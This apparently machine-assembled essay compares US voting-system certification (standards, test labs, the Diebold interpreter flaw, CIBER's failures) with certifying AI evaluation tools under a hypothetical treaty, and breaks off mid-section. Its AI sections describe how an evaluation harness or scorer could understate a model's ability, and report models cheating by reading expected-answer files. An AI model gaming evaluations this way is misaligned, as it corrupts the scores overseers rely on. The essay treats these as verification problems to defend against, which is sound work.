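# Certifying voting-system software in the United States, and what its failures teach about certifying AI evaluation tools

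## Election software, AI evaluation tools and what certification means

In the United States, private laboratories test the machines and software that count votes, and public authorities approve each system based on the laboratories' reports. National testing of this kind began in 1994 in response to a finding that state and local election offices lacked the technical skill to judge such systems on their own. It covers the equipment, its software and its manuals. Its record is mixed. In 2007, university teams working for California found serious flaws in three systems that had passed.

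Like voting software, an AI evaluation tool produces a number for other people to rely on. It gives an AI model tasks, scores the results and reports a figure. No treaty makes anything depend on such a figure. If one did, the countries that signed it would have to work out how people who did not write a program can come to rely on what it reports, a problem American election officials have worked on for more than thirty years.

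### The parts of a voting system

Congress defined "voting system" broadly in the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), the statute behind the present federal programme. According to *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton, 2023), the definition covers all the equipment, with its software and documentation, that officials use to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and keep the records an audit needs. It also covers certain practices, such as identifying the version of each component and recording its defects. The authorities therefore approve a voting system as a collection of all these things.

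The voting system that Diebold sold to California counties in the mid-2000s is a good example because *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) describes it for readers with no technical background. The system centred on GEMS, election management software that ran on a computer at the county office. County staff used GEMS to lay out the ballots before an election and add up the votes afterwards. Polling places had a touchscreen machine, an optical scanner, or both. The touchscreen machine, known as a direct-recording electronic machine (DRE), displayed the ballot and stored the voter's choices electronically. The scanner read paper ballots on which voters had filled in ovals. A removable memory card carried the ballot layout from GEMS to the machines and brought the votes back.

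Before the election, staff entered the races and candidates in GEMS, which wrote a "ballot definition" onto each card. They were then supposed to run a logic and accuracy test, in which someone casts a known pattern of test votes and checks whether the machine reports the expected totals. On election day, poll workers printed a "zero report" to show that the counters were at zero.

A voter using the touchscreen received a smartcard that brought up the right ballot. She made her choices and checked a printout of them through a plastic window. When she cast the ballot, the machine saved an electronic record to its memory card and disabled the smartcard so that nobody could vote twice with it. The printout rolled into a locked canister. A voter with a paper ballot fed it into the scanner, which read the marks, added the votes to the candidates' counts and dropped the sheet into a locked box.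 If the voter had filled in too many ovals in one race, the scanner could return the ballot.

After the polls closed, poll workers sent the cards to the county office, or sent the whole machine with the card still sealed inside. Both machines also had modems, so a county could have the votes sent by telephone line instead. GEMS copied the votes into its database, tabulated them and printed the results. For absentee ballots, the county often ran scanners at its own office that sent their readings straight to GEMS and kept no tally. Because GEMS was used both to set up the election and to count the votes, a mistake in it could attach a candidate's name to the wrong counter before anyone voted, or add the votes incorrectly afterwards.

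The outline has not changed much since. In Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, the chief poll worker of each precinct still carries the scanner's memory card back to the county office along with the paper ballots, and staff upload it to computers that never connect to the internet, according to the county's *How do Poll Workers gather the results from my polling location*. The mix of machines has changed. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal body that now runs the programme, reports in its *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025) that 90 percent of the jurisdictions that answered a federal survey in 2022 used scanners to count ballots, and that touchscreen machines that record votes directly have declined sharply over two decades.

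### The parts of an AI evaluation tool

AI evaluation tools have no federal definition, but working examples are public. The UK government's AI Security Institute built *Inspect*, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. Inspect's documentation names most of the parts of such a tool.

An evaluation starts with the task set, which in Inspect is usually a table with two columns, one for the question or instruction and one for the correct answer or grading guidance. The harness gives the model the instructions, along with the tools, memory and time it is allowed, and records what happens. (Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" more broadly, for all the infrastructure that runs an evaluation from end to end.) Many tasks ask a model to write and run code, so the tool provides an isolated test environment, or sandbox, to contain it. Inspect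 can use several existing systems for this, including Docker and Kubernetes. The scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the report gives the totals.

One of Inspect's demonstration evaluations tests whether a model can keep track of what other people know. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The listed answer is "pantry". Inspect prompts the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and revise its answer. The answers are in ordinary prose, and simple word matching would misjudge many of them, so Inspect uses a language model to grade them. The reported score therefore depends on one model's judgement of another's wording, even in an example this simple.

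Deciding what to score is also difficult when a task involves action. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the attempt ends. In its example, a model may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A scorer that checks only the final message will count some failures as successes.

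An AI evaluation therefore turns an attempt into a score in roughly the way an election turns a vote into a count. Somebody defines the items in advance, a machine presents them, one program interprets the response, and another adds up the results. A scanner, however, has no influence on which candidate a voter prefers. Ballot layout can mislead people, as federal officials said after the 2000 presidential election, but the preference exists before the ballot does. An evaluation harness partly determines the performance it helps to measure, because a model that gets ten minutes when it needs an hour, or lacks a tool it needs, will fail tasks it could have done. Anyone who certifies an evaluation tool has to examine the conditions of the attempt as well as the scoring.

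### Certification, qualification and accreditation

People use these words loosely, and a reader of older documents can easily go wrong.

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a named version of a product meets a stated standard. The decision covers only that version. Hoke and Kettyle list the approved Diebold components by exact version number (GEMS 1.18.24, for instance) and point out that a component with the same name but a different number has no legal approval in California. At the federal level today, a laboratory tests the system against the guidelines and the manufacturer's own claims, then sends a report and a recommendation to the EAC, which reviews the report and makes the decision.

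Accreditation is a formal decision that a laboratory is competent to test voting systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates applicants and recommends laboratories to the EAC, which accredits them. Accreditation is not a judgment about any particular voting machine or about the laboratory's earlier reports. In its *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2007), the EAC said that it draws no conclusions about laboratories' past work when it assesses them.

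Before 2007, national approval was called qualification, and the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED), a private body, ran the programme. NASED examined the laboratories' reports and, if it accepted them, issued a qualification number. "Certified" then usually referred to a later decision by an individual state, but even the officials in charge used the word inconsistently. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) wrote the early standards, and the overview published with its *Voting Systems Performance and Test Standards* (2002) describes the laboratories as "certified" by NASED, where "accredited" would be correct. The laboratories were called Independent Testing Authorities (ITAs) before 2007 and have been called Voting System Test Laboratories (VSTLs) since then.

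Officials also certify election results, which is a different use of the word. The EAC's *Election Security* (2026) tells voters that the figures on the news are unofficial until officials certify them. Certifying results is a decision about a single election's count, while the voting system's certificate may be years old by then and rests on tests of sample equipment. Shanton places federal certification early in a system's life, followed by other checks such as acceptance tests on the machines a county receives and audits of paper records after the vote.

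### The American programme since 1990

A 1975 joint federal report blamed computer problems in elections on a shortage of technical skills in state and local government. Congress funded the drafting of national standards from 1984, and the FEC approved the first Voting System Standards (VSS) in January 1990. Some of the problems behind the standards were mundane. *Independent Testing of Voting Systems*, an account of the programme from the NASED years, mentions manufacturers that went out of business and left their customers with unsupported systems, and machines that were damaged in warehouses in Phoenix and Hilo.

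The 1990 standards called for independent testing without settling who would do it. NASED volunteered in 1992 and accredited its first laboratory in 1994. By the time the FEC revised the standards in 2002, more than thirty systems or parts of systems had gone through the process.

In response to the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed HAVA in 2002. The act created the EAC and made it responsible for the guidelines, the accreditation of laboratories and the certification of systems. The handover was slow and somewhat disorderly. The commission adopted the first Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), which replaced the VSS, on 13 December 2005. In July 2006, a few months before a general election, NASED announced that it was ending its own programme, and the EAC had to set up a temporary programme that approved only modifications to existing systems. The full federal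 programme took effect on 1 January 2007, and the commission accredited its first two laboratories that February.

The EAC revised the guidelines modestly in 2015 and adopted a thorough rewrite, VVSG 2.0, on 10 February 2021. VVSG 2.0 has fifteen broad principles and over a thousand detailed requirements. Manufacturers took more than four years to get a system certified under it. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) dates the first certificate to 7 July 2025 and the second to 26 November 2025. Of the 88 entries on that list in January 2026, 81 had certificates under the 2005 guidelines and five under the 2002 standards. These older certificates remain valid, and counties may still buy the systems, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration*. In September 2025 an advisory committee was still discussing a draft VVSG 2.1, according to the Congressional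 Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025).

No federal law requires states to buy federally certified voting equipment. The act leaves the use of accredited laboratories to "the option of a State", in the text FindLaw reproduces. Every system used in federal elections must still meet some minimum requirements. For example, it must let voters correct a ballot before casting it and produce a permanent paper record that can be used in a manual recount.

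Most states have nevertheless written some part of the programme into their own law. The exact number is unclear because the EAC's overview is inconsistent. Its text gives forty-one, but its state-by-state table marks fewer. The overview also quotes a Tennessee statute requiring federal certification for new precinct scanners, yet lists Tennessee among the states that require nothing beyond HAVA's minimum. According to the table, eleven states and the District of Columbia require the federal certificate itself. Others, such as Kentucky and Arizona, require testing to federal standards or by a federally accredited laboratory, and California runs its own programme, with standards that must at least match the federal ones. Shanton notes that the voluntary guidelines shape what manufacturers design and sell, because so many of their customers have made some of the programme compulsory.

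### An invented agreement between two states

Vote counting is comparable to AI evaluation because both can require people to accept results they dislike from systems they don't control. A losing candidate has to accept a total produced by software that other people wrote, on machines that other people looked after. A state that relied on an AI evaluation to restrain a rival would be in the same position, with fewer courts to turn to.

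Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree not to deploy any AI model that succeeds in 40% or more of 1,000 agreed test runs. The evaluation tool records 300 successes, or 30%, for A's new model, and A announces that it is free to deploy it. B must decide whether to believe the figure. No such agreement exists, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats mutual checks on model evaluations as a possibility for future agreements.

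If A's model reached the limit of 400 successes, the tool recorded at least 100 successes as failures. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. A model with a true success rate of 40% would average 400 successes in 1,000 independent runs, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a result of 300 is more than six standard deviations below that average. B's doubts must therefore be about the tool or how A used it.

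Any part of the tool could lose those 100 successes. Someone could load harder tasks than the ones the two states agreed on. The harness could cut attempts short, or the isolated environment could block a file that a task needs. The scorer could reject correct answers because of their format. The report could leave out a batch of runs, or describe a weaker model than the one A means to deploy. Any of these could be accidental or deliberate, and B could not tell which from the reported 300.

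A faulty scorer could also hurt A. If A's model succeeded 380 times but the scorer reported 410, A would lose the use of a model that the agreement allows. So both states have a reason to want the tool examined, though A gains from errors that lower the score and B gains from errors that raise it.

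## Writing the requirements that the software is tested against

Before anyone could examine the tool that gave A's model 300 successes, the two states would have to write down what a correct tool does. The FEC, and later the EAC, had to do the same for voting machines. Much of what officials want from a voting machine is easy to turn into a test, but it is harder to write a test for resistance to tampering, which a suspicious loser is likely to care about most.

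### From a requirement to a pass or fail

Many VVSG requirements are general statements about design that two competent people can read differently. The EAC therefore publishes test assertions for some of them. A test assertion is a specific condition that a laboratory can find true or false. According to the EAC's *VVSG 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.0*, the aim is for a system to get the same result whichever laboratory tests it.

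One requirement is titled "Accurately detect imperfect marks". Voters don't always fill in ovals as neatly as instructed, and a scanner that ignores a thin pencil stroke loses a vote. But a laboratory can't tell from the title how imperfect a mark can be before the scanner may ignore it. In version 1.0 of the assertions, the EAC specified that the system must detect a line 1 millimetre thick made with any of ten grades of pencil, from HB to 9B.

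The laboratory then needs a test method, a procedure for finding out whether the assertion holds. The EAC's *Chapter 2*, part of an earlier set of recommended guidelines, lists several kinds, including expert inspection, functional tests of what the system visibly does, and tests with human subjects. The pencil line needs a functional test. Laboratory staff could rule 1 mm lines through the ovals on blank ballots with each of the ten pencils, feed the ballots through the scanner, and compare its record with the marks. The scanner passes if it records every line as a vote.

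Even this assertion leaves the laboratory to decide how long the line should be, how hard to press, how many ballots to run with each pencil, and whether one miss in a thousand counts as a failure. Two laboratories that made these choices differently could reach different results on the same scanner.

The EAC left the pencil assertion out of *VVSG 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.1*, and the list in *Version 1.3* (2023) skips from item G to item I. The missing letter suggests that the requirement still exists but has no assertion. In Version 1.1, the nearby assertions require the manufacturer to document which marks its system treats as valid, ambiguous or invalid, and require the system to read ballots accordingly. A scanner that ignored faint pencil lines could presumably meet those assertions if its documentation said that it did so.

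Writing a requirement does not guarantee that laboratories will test it. *Documentation Review of the Hart InterCivic System 6.2.1 Voting System* (Hall and Quilter, 2007) found that the laboratories had not tested this certified system against some items in the 2002 standards.

### What a finite test can establish

Accuracy is easier to specify because the laboratory can count errors. In version 1.0, an optical scanning system had to accurately interpret at least 10,000,000 ballot positions, which are the places where a voter could make a mark. In version 1.1, the EAC changed this to 1,670,000 positions without error for each different counting device in the system.

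If a scanner misreads each position independently with probability *p*, its chance of reading *n* positions without error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A scanner that misreads one position in 500,000 would read 1,670,000 positions without error, and so pass, only about 3.5% of the time. One that misreads one in 10,000,000 would pass about 85% of the time. People can use these probabilities to debate whether the test is strict enough.

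Many other requirements are just as easy to check. In version 1.1's temperature test, the system runs for 104 consecutive hours, 80 of them between 50 and 95 degrees Fahrenheit, and counts ballots for 15 minutes of each hour. The manufacturer's code must follow published style conventions that at least two organisations outside the voting-machine industry use.

"Secure against tampering" is a claim about everything an attacker might try. A laboratory can try a hundred attacks without success and still not be certain that the next one will fail. The probability calculation doesn't help, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. A scanner could read 1,670,000 positions perfectly and still follow altered instructions on its memory card.

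Laboratories can check the EAC's own assertions, but passing them doesn't always show that a system is secure. The VVSG 2.0 requirement titled "Prevent tampering with code" has only one assertion in EAC version 1.1, which is that the manufacturer must provide documents describing how it protects the code. Assertions are meant to make laboratories reach the same result, and any two would agree on whether those documents exist, but a county learns very little from a pass about whether the protection works. Another assertion forbids any vulnerability listed in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. A laboratory can check this too, but the check misses flaws that nobody has reported.

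It is easier to write a requirement against an attack that someone has already demonstrated. Version 1.1 also requires voting devices to detect and prevent the accumulation of negative votes. An investigator had shown in Florida in 2005 that a Diebold scanner would accept them.

### The rules for source code in 2002

The FEC's 2002 standards required laboratories to examine source code, the text that programmers write, as well as the machine's behaviour. The FEC's *Voting System Standards Volume I* (2002) steered that examination towards the way programmers had written the code: how they named things, what comments they left for other readers, and which control constructs they used. (Control constructs are the loops and branches that decide which instruction runs next.)

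Style rules make code easier for other people to review and repair, and a reviewer can usually tell whether a programmer has followed a naming rule. But a program can follow every style rule and still give an attacker control of the machine. The interpreter in Diebold's voting machines is an example, and a different rule in the same standards should have kept it out.

That rule banned interpreted code. Programmers usually compile a voting machine's main program, translating it in advance into instructions that the processor can run. The laboratory can examine the program, and the machine then runs that version. With interpreted code, a program called an interpreter reads further instructions from a file and carries them out as it goes. Anyone who can change the file can change what the machine does without altering the program that the laboratory tested.

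The ban had an exception for code that met certain security provisions, but the section it cited for those provisions did not exist. Manufacturers and laboratories therefore could not properly apply the exception.

### The interpreter in Diebold's machines

Diebold's optical scanner, the AV-OS, and its touchscreen machine, the AV-TSx, had both won approval with a built-in interpreter for AccuBasic, Diebold's own programming language. The interpreter ran small programs, or scripts, that printed reports such as the zero report at the start of election day. Diebold stored the scripts on the removable memory card, along with the votes. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006) reports that the laboratories had not thoroughly tested or reviewed these scripts when they reviewed the rest of the code.

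The Finnish investigator Harri Hursti showed why this mattered in Leon County, Florida, by changing the contents of a memory card in two ways. First, he gave the candidates votes before the election began, for example plus seven for Smith and minus seven for Jones, so that the false votes cancelled out in the total. The scanner's counters went back to zero after 65,535, so a counter that started at 65,529 behaved as if it had started at minus seven. Second, he replaced the script that printed the zero report with one that printed zeros whatever the counters held, so poll workers would have seen a normal report. Hursti needed no password and no access to the county's GEMS computer.

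The discovery came while Diebold was trying to win more than $40 million in sales in California. In January 2006 the *Oakland Tribune* reported that these tiny files were the only remaining obstacle to those sales, in an article that *Diebold's interpreted source code* (kimalex, 2006) quotes at length.

California's Secretary of State asked Wagner and a group of other computer scientists to examine the code. They had it for about four weeks, without manuals or a working machine. Three of them read all 1,838 lines of the scanner's interpreter, then checked the touchscreen's version for the same faults. Their report, dated 14 February 2006, confirmed that Hursti's attack was real. They also found 16 further vulnerabilities in the scanner's interpreter and 10 in the touchscreen's.

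Several of these were buffer overruns, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside space for and the surplus overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the surplus carefully can replace the program's instructions with their own. The AccuBasic interpreter was vulnerable because its programmers had assumed that every script on a card came from Diebold's own compiler, and the interpreter did not check. Someone who altered a card could take complete control of the scanner, change the totals and then erase the evidence from the card.

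Ordinary tests, such as scanning ballots, would not have revealed these flaws, because they had no effect unless somebody had tampered with a card. Reading the code line by line was not entirely reliable either. The team later ran a commercial program that searches code for dangerous patterns, and its second warning pointed to a flaw that all three readers had missed.

The same reviewers described the code as clean, well structured and well commented, and its clarity as "about as good as any commercial code we have ever reviewed". They faulted the programmers for not checking inputs defensively. A laboratory reviewer looking at names, comments and control constructs would have found little wrong with the program, even though it had 16 security flaws.

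The team confirmed only one flaw by experiment, on an ordinary PC, and accepted that some of the others might be impossible to exploit on a real machine. They also considered the risks manageable, since each repair needed only a few lines of code. The touchscreen already used a secret key to check whether anyone had changed the card. But Diebold had given every touchscreen in the country the same default key, and researchers had published it in 2003, so the check worked only where county staff had replaced the key.

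Wagner and colleagues thought the ban might have been aimed only at powerful programming languages. AccuBasic was very limited, and if its interpreter worked properly, a script could read the vote counters but not change them. Still, the standard's text was clear, and the EAC had kept the same wording in its 2005 guidelines. The researchers concluded that Diebold would have to remove the interpreter or the authorities would have to change the standard.

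I think the case for the ban is stronger than the language's restrictions suggest, because even a flawless interpreter would run a script that prints a false zero report. In some places, including Florida, the scanner's printed report was also the legal result of the election.

The current assertions have no such exception. Under version 1.1 of the EAC's test assertions for VVSG 2.0, voting software must not interpret instructions or logic from configuration files or any other data source. A manufacturer might still dispute whether a ballot layout file contains "logic".

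### What changed in VVSG 2.0

The EAC organised VVSG 2.0 under fifteen principles and numbered each requirement after the principle it serves, so a laboratory that finds a requirement unclear can still see its purpose. Hart InterCivic, a voting-machine manufacturer, wrote in *VVSG 2.0 A Summary* (2023) that it expected the new guidelines to require "significant redevelopment" of voting systems, which helps explain why certified systems took so long to appear.

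The most important new requirement is software independence, which means that an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Under version 1.1 of the EAC's assertions, a paper-based system must produce a paper record of the votes cast, and a cryptographic system must produce a mathematical proof that the votes are valid. This avoids part of the tampering problem, because a laboratory can check whether a machine produces a paper record even though it can't show that a program has no hidden flaws. Paper would also have helped against the attacks on Diebold's scanner, since Wagner and colleagues found that officials could have detected them only by recounting the original ballots.

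The EAC also tried to reduce the number of ways into the voting system. Its *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021) call for an air gap, meaning no network connection, between the voting system and other election systems such as electronic pollbooks.

Testing under VVSG 2.0 includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. A technical committee had already proposed open-ended vulnerability testing, to find flaws that a systematic list of tests might miss, in the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2007), a set of recommendations that never took effect. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but the value of an unsuccessful one depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so two laboratories could easily reach different results on the same machine.

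### How a scoring rule can decide an AI result

Requirements for an AI evaluation tool would have to define success, and a reasonable change in that definition can greatly change the result.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

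In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The figure depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR called none of the three robust.

The agreement between A and B would have the same weakness if it did not mention cheating. Suppose that A's model completed 300 of the 1,000 runs honestly and cheated in another 250, perhaps by finding the file with the expected answers. If the scorer counts cheating as failure, the model scores 30% and A can deploy it. If the scorer counts cheating as success, the model scores 55% and A cannot deploy it. If the scorer discards those runs, the model has 300 successes in 750, or 40%, which is exactly the limit.

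There is a case for each rule. Counting the run as a failure makes sense because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the task. But that rule would reward A for having a model that cheats often, because the model might have solved many of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success avoids this, but may restrict a model for abilities it doesn't have. Discarding the runs shrinks the sample and may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks. A laboratory can't choose among these rules on technical grounds alone, so the two states would have to choose before anyone ran the test.

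Once they had chosen, they could write the rule as a test assertion: "The scorer MUST record a failure when the model has read the file of expected answers." A laboratory could prepare several hundred attempts whose correct scores both states had agreed on, including some with this kind of cheating, and check whether the scorer's results match. This would resemble the logic and accuracy test that counties run before an election. It would not show how the scorer handles kinds of cheating that nobody thought to include.

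### Requirements for the tool that A and B would share

The following proposed requirements are based on the ways the tool could lose 100 successes. As with the VVSG's requirements, a laboratory can conclusively test some of them but not all.

| Requirement | Can a laboratory test it? | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| The tool uses the agreed tasks | Yes | Compare a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, with the one in the agreement |
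| Every run gets the agreed time, tools and memory | Yes, for the runs examined | Run a small program in place of the model and record what the harness gives it |
| The test environment contains every file a task needs | Yes | Run a known correct solution to each task |
| The scorer follows the agreed rules | Partly | Score prepared attempts with known results, including known kinds of cheating |
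| The report includes all 1,000 runs | Partly | Number the runs in advance and compare the records with the reported total |
| A deploys the model that was tested | Not by testing the tool | Compare the tested model with the deployed one, which requires access to A's computers |
| The score reflects the model's full ability | No | Try other harnesses, any of which might raise the score but none of which can prove that it is the maximum |
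| Nobody can tamper with the tool undetected | No | Review the code and attack the tool, which can reveal flaws but can't rule them out |

For the first row, A and B could borrow a requirement from VVSG 2.0. Under the EAC's version 1.1 assertions, officials must be able to check the hash of installed voting software without the manufacturer's help or its proprietary software. If A had built the tool, B would want to check the hash independently too, because a checking program supplied by A could display the expected hash regardless of what was installed.

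The states would also need to agree on who may change the requirements. EAC staff revise the test assertions after hearing from laboratories, manufacturers and election officials, and the commission's executive director gives final approval. Under this process, the EAC dropped the pencil line and cut the number of ballot positions between versions. Under an agreement with a 40% limit, an equally small edit to the rule on cheating could decide whether A may deploy its model, so neither state could safely leave such edits to the other.

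## Choosing, paying and supervising the test laboratory

However carefully A and B wrote their requirements, someone would have to test the tool against them, and someone would have to hire that tester. In the United States, a company that makes voting machines chooses the laboratory that tests them and pays its fees. Critics have argued for about twenty years that this arrangement rewards leniency. Federal assessors found serious failures at one important laboratory in 2006 and at another in 2008, and the payments only partly explain what they found.

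### How a manufacturer hires its examiner

The current rules are in the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 9 March 2026. A manufacturer that wants a federal certificate names an accredited laboratory on its application and signs a contract with it. The laboratory confirms that the system is ready, writes a test plan and sends it directly to the EAC. Once the EAC approves the plan, the laboratory writes test cases, which are step-by-step procedures that trained staff can repeat. It runs the tests and sends the EAC a report, attesting that it followed the plan or explained any departures, and that it reported every failure. The EAC then decides whether to certify the system.

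Several rules limit the manufacturer's influence over testing. Its staff may not take part in any test that counts towards the certificate, and they may approach the machine only while someone from the laboratory watches. The laboratory must refuse any payment that depends on the result. A manufacturer can't change laboratories during testing, and if it abandons a test and applies again later, it must return to the same laboratory. This prevents it from taking the same system to another laboratory in search of a better result.

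The EAC's conflict-of-interest rules also bar testers and their spouses from owning shares in the manufacturer or a direct competitor. Testers may accept coffee and doughnuts from a manufacturer, but not a meal. The EAC defines a conflict as a case where the result of a test has a "direct and predictable effect" on the laboratory's finances. But it exempts the biggest financial tie, the contract to do certification testing, because it considers testing the laboratory's duty and not an outside interest.

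### The case against letting manufacturers choose

David Wagner, one of the computer scientists who had read Diebold's interpreter, said that because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, the laboratories have "a perverse incentive" to put the manufacturers' interests above the public's. He made this criticism in written testimony for a congressional hearing on 19 July 2006 and again in May 2007, at the hearing that the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published as *Certification and Testing of Electronic Voting Systems* (2007).

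Laboratories have an incentive to be lenient because they want future business. A laboratory that fails a system, or takes a long time to test it, costs the manufacturer sales, and the manufacturer can take its next system elsewhere. Requirements often leave the tester some discretion, such as how hard to press the pencil when testing a scanner on faint marks, so a laboratory that wants to keep a customer can favor the manufacturer without taking a bribe or falsifying a result. Banning payments that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the laboratory would still want the manufacturer's next contract.

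Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, made the same argument at the 2007 hearing. His written evidence, *Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2007), quoted a submission in which Wyle Laboratories compared a laboratory and its clients to a lawyer and client, or a doctor and client. The comparison alarmed critics because a lawyer owes loyalty to the person who pays. The comparison with a doctor is slightly better, since doctors have to give patients bad news, but a laboratory's client is not the voters, who most need to hear bad news about a voting machine.

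Manufacturers rejected the criticism. Their trade group, the Election Technology Council, had described the testing process as "Comprehensive, Rigorous, and Objective" in the title of a November 2005 paper. Congress printed the paper with the record of *Voting Machines* (2006), a joint hearing of the House Administration and Science committees.

The EAC's chair, Donetta Davidson, agreed with the critics at the 2007 hearing that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. She said the EAC wanted Congress to let it collect the fees and select the laboratory, perhaps by lot. Mac Slingerlend, the chief executive of CIBER, whose laboratory was then in trouble with the EAC, said his company had no problem with the idea. As of 2026, manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that test their systems.

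### CIBER and the assessment of July 2006

CIBER, a large information technology company, tested voting software at a small office in Huntsville, Alabama. Members of Congress cited an estimate that it had tested the software in more than 70 percent of the voting machines used in November 2006. Under NASED's programme, CIBER examined the software that counties used to set up elections and combine the results, while Wyle, also in Huntsville, examined the machines that voters used. The two companies later agreed to work as a team.

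When the EAC set up its temporary programme in 2006, NIST was not going to recommend laboratories until after the November election. The EAC therefore sent an assessor, Steven Freeman, to examine CIBER and Wyle from 17 to 22 July. In his *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, Freeman was fairly positive about Wyle, which had a well-defined system for checking the quality of its work and generally used it. CIBER had written such a system in 2005 but had not put critical parts of it into practice, and its staff did not follow their own procedures.

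CIBER also had no standard test methods. The director of its voting laboratory told Freeman that staff usually ran the manufacturer's own tests or wrote new ones for each product. A manufacturer could therefore both choose CIBER and influence how it interpreted a requirement. Freeman compared CIBER's reports with Wyle's and found that sometimes neither laboratory had run a test because each expected the other to run it.

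The director blamed CIBER's head office, which he said didn't give staff time for quality management. That is plausible, because voting work was a small part of CIBER's business. Slingerlend told Congress it was about a quarter of one percent of what his billion-dollar company did, or roughly $2.5 million a year if he meant revenue.

### From the private letter to the public termination

Wyle and SysTest, a laboratory in Denver, received interim accreditation in August 2006, but CIBER did not. On 15 September the EAC sent CIBER its conditions. CIBER had to develop standardised tests, stop relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers, and set up a way to confirm that every required test had been run. Thomas Wilkey, the EAC's executive director, later summarised these conditions for the commissioners in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007).

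Freeman returned in December and found significant improvements, along with problems that CIBER had not yet fixed. CIBER replied on 3 January 2007 but marked several answers "TBD" (to be determined).

The public learned of this only on 4 January, when the New York Times reported that the federal government had barred CIBER from testing. According to Norden, New York State had not known either, although it was using CIBER to test machines at the time. IT World Canada reported that the state soon told CIBER to stop work on a $3 million contract, while the EAC was still declining to give state officials its assessment. According to Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007), the EAC said it would publish the reports once it had decided on CIBER's application.

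The EAC posted the assessment on 26 January, six months after Freeman's visit and almost three months after a general election. Norden attributes the release to the news report and the weeks of public pressure that followed. Wilkey gave a more technical reason in his letter to CIBER about the release. CIBER had told the EAC the day before that it had given the documents to a third party, which in the EAC's view had already made them public.

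Wilkey's letter of 1 February 2007 listed 31 points, all but a few of which CIBER had to address by 5 March. For example, CIBER still had to develop a method for testing security. It had also told the EAC that it was unaware of many of the requirements because it had expected Wyle to cover them. CIBER sent a large set of documents on 27 February. The assessor was still reviewing them when Wyle announced, in a memorandum that the EAC received on 1 May, that it had hired Jack Cobb and Shawn Southworth, who had directed CIBER's voting laboratory, from CIBER. At the hearing six days later, Slingerlend named Southworth as the person historically responsible for the testing and did not mention that he had left.

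The EAC asked CIBER about its staff on 11 May 2007 and terminated CIBER's application on 13 June. Davidson (2007) explained in letters to election officials and Congress that CIBER had not reported a change in key staff, which the interim programme required it to do. The EAC had closed that programme in February and saw no point in continuing with the application. It had never accredited CIBER, and it never formally decided whether CIBER's tests had been good enough.

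CIBER's application to the permanent programme continued. CIBER had applied on 14 September 2006, a day before the EAC sent its conditions, and NIST recommended it on 12 June 2008, according to the list *Voting System Testing Laboratories That Have Applied to NVLAP*. The EAC then accredited CIBER as its fifth laboratory, according to Scoop's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*. The accreditation had expired by 2019.

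### How good was CIBER's defence?

CIBER's main argument was that it had been accredited when it did the earlier tests and had met the standards then in force. A spokeswoman told reporters in January 2007 that the audit therefore did not reflect on the accuracy of those tests. Slingerlend blamed poor record-keeping. He said the man who ran the laboratory knew the systems well but, like a cook without recipes, didn't write down what he did. He also complained that the EAC had changed the requirements by asking CIBER to meet the 2005 guidelines when the other laboratories had needed to meet only the 2002 standards.

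NASED shares the blame because it had accredited CIBER and accepted the lab's reports for years. Missing records don't prove that a test never happened.

But no change in federal rules can excuse CIBER for ignoring its own written procedures, as Freeman found it had. The complaint that the requirements kept changing is also doubtful, since the EAC's list of February 2007 refers repeatedly to the 2002 standards. And there was evidence of missing tests as well as missing paperwork. Douglas Kellner, co-chair of New York's board of elections, told the 2007 hearing that the manufacturer ES&S had asked the state to waive a rule about source code. ES&S pointed out that NASED had approved its system even though the 2002 standards contained the same rule. When Kellner asked how, he learned that CIBER had not tested for the rule and had not mentioned this in its report. When asked whether CIBER had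 checked that system's code against the 2002 standards, its vice president for contracts said he would have to ask the technical staff.

New York's experience also suggests that manufacturers' money was not the only cause of poor testing. The state hired CIBER with its own funds, and CIBER's work was still poor. An engineering company that the state hired to check CIBER's test plan found that the plan lacked methods for testing most of the state's requirements. But New York, unlike a manufacturer waiting to sell its machines, had a reason to hire a second company to check the first.

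### SysTest in 2008

SysTest is a better case for judging the new system because it had passed the full accreditation process. The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), the part of NIST that evaluates laboratories, approved it in January 2007. In May of that year, Davidson told Congress that NIST's process was thorough and that she was confident in the laboratories it had approved.

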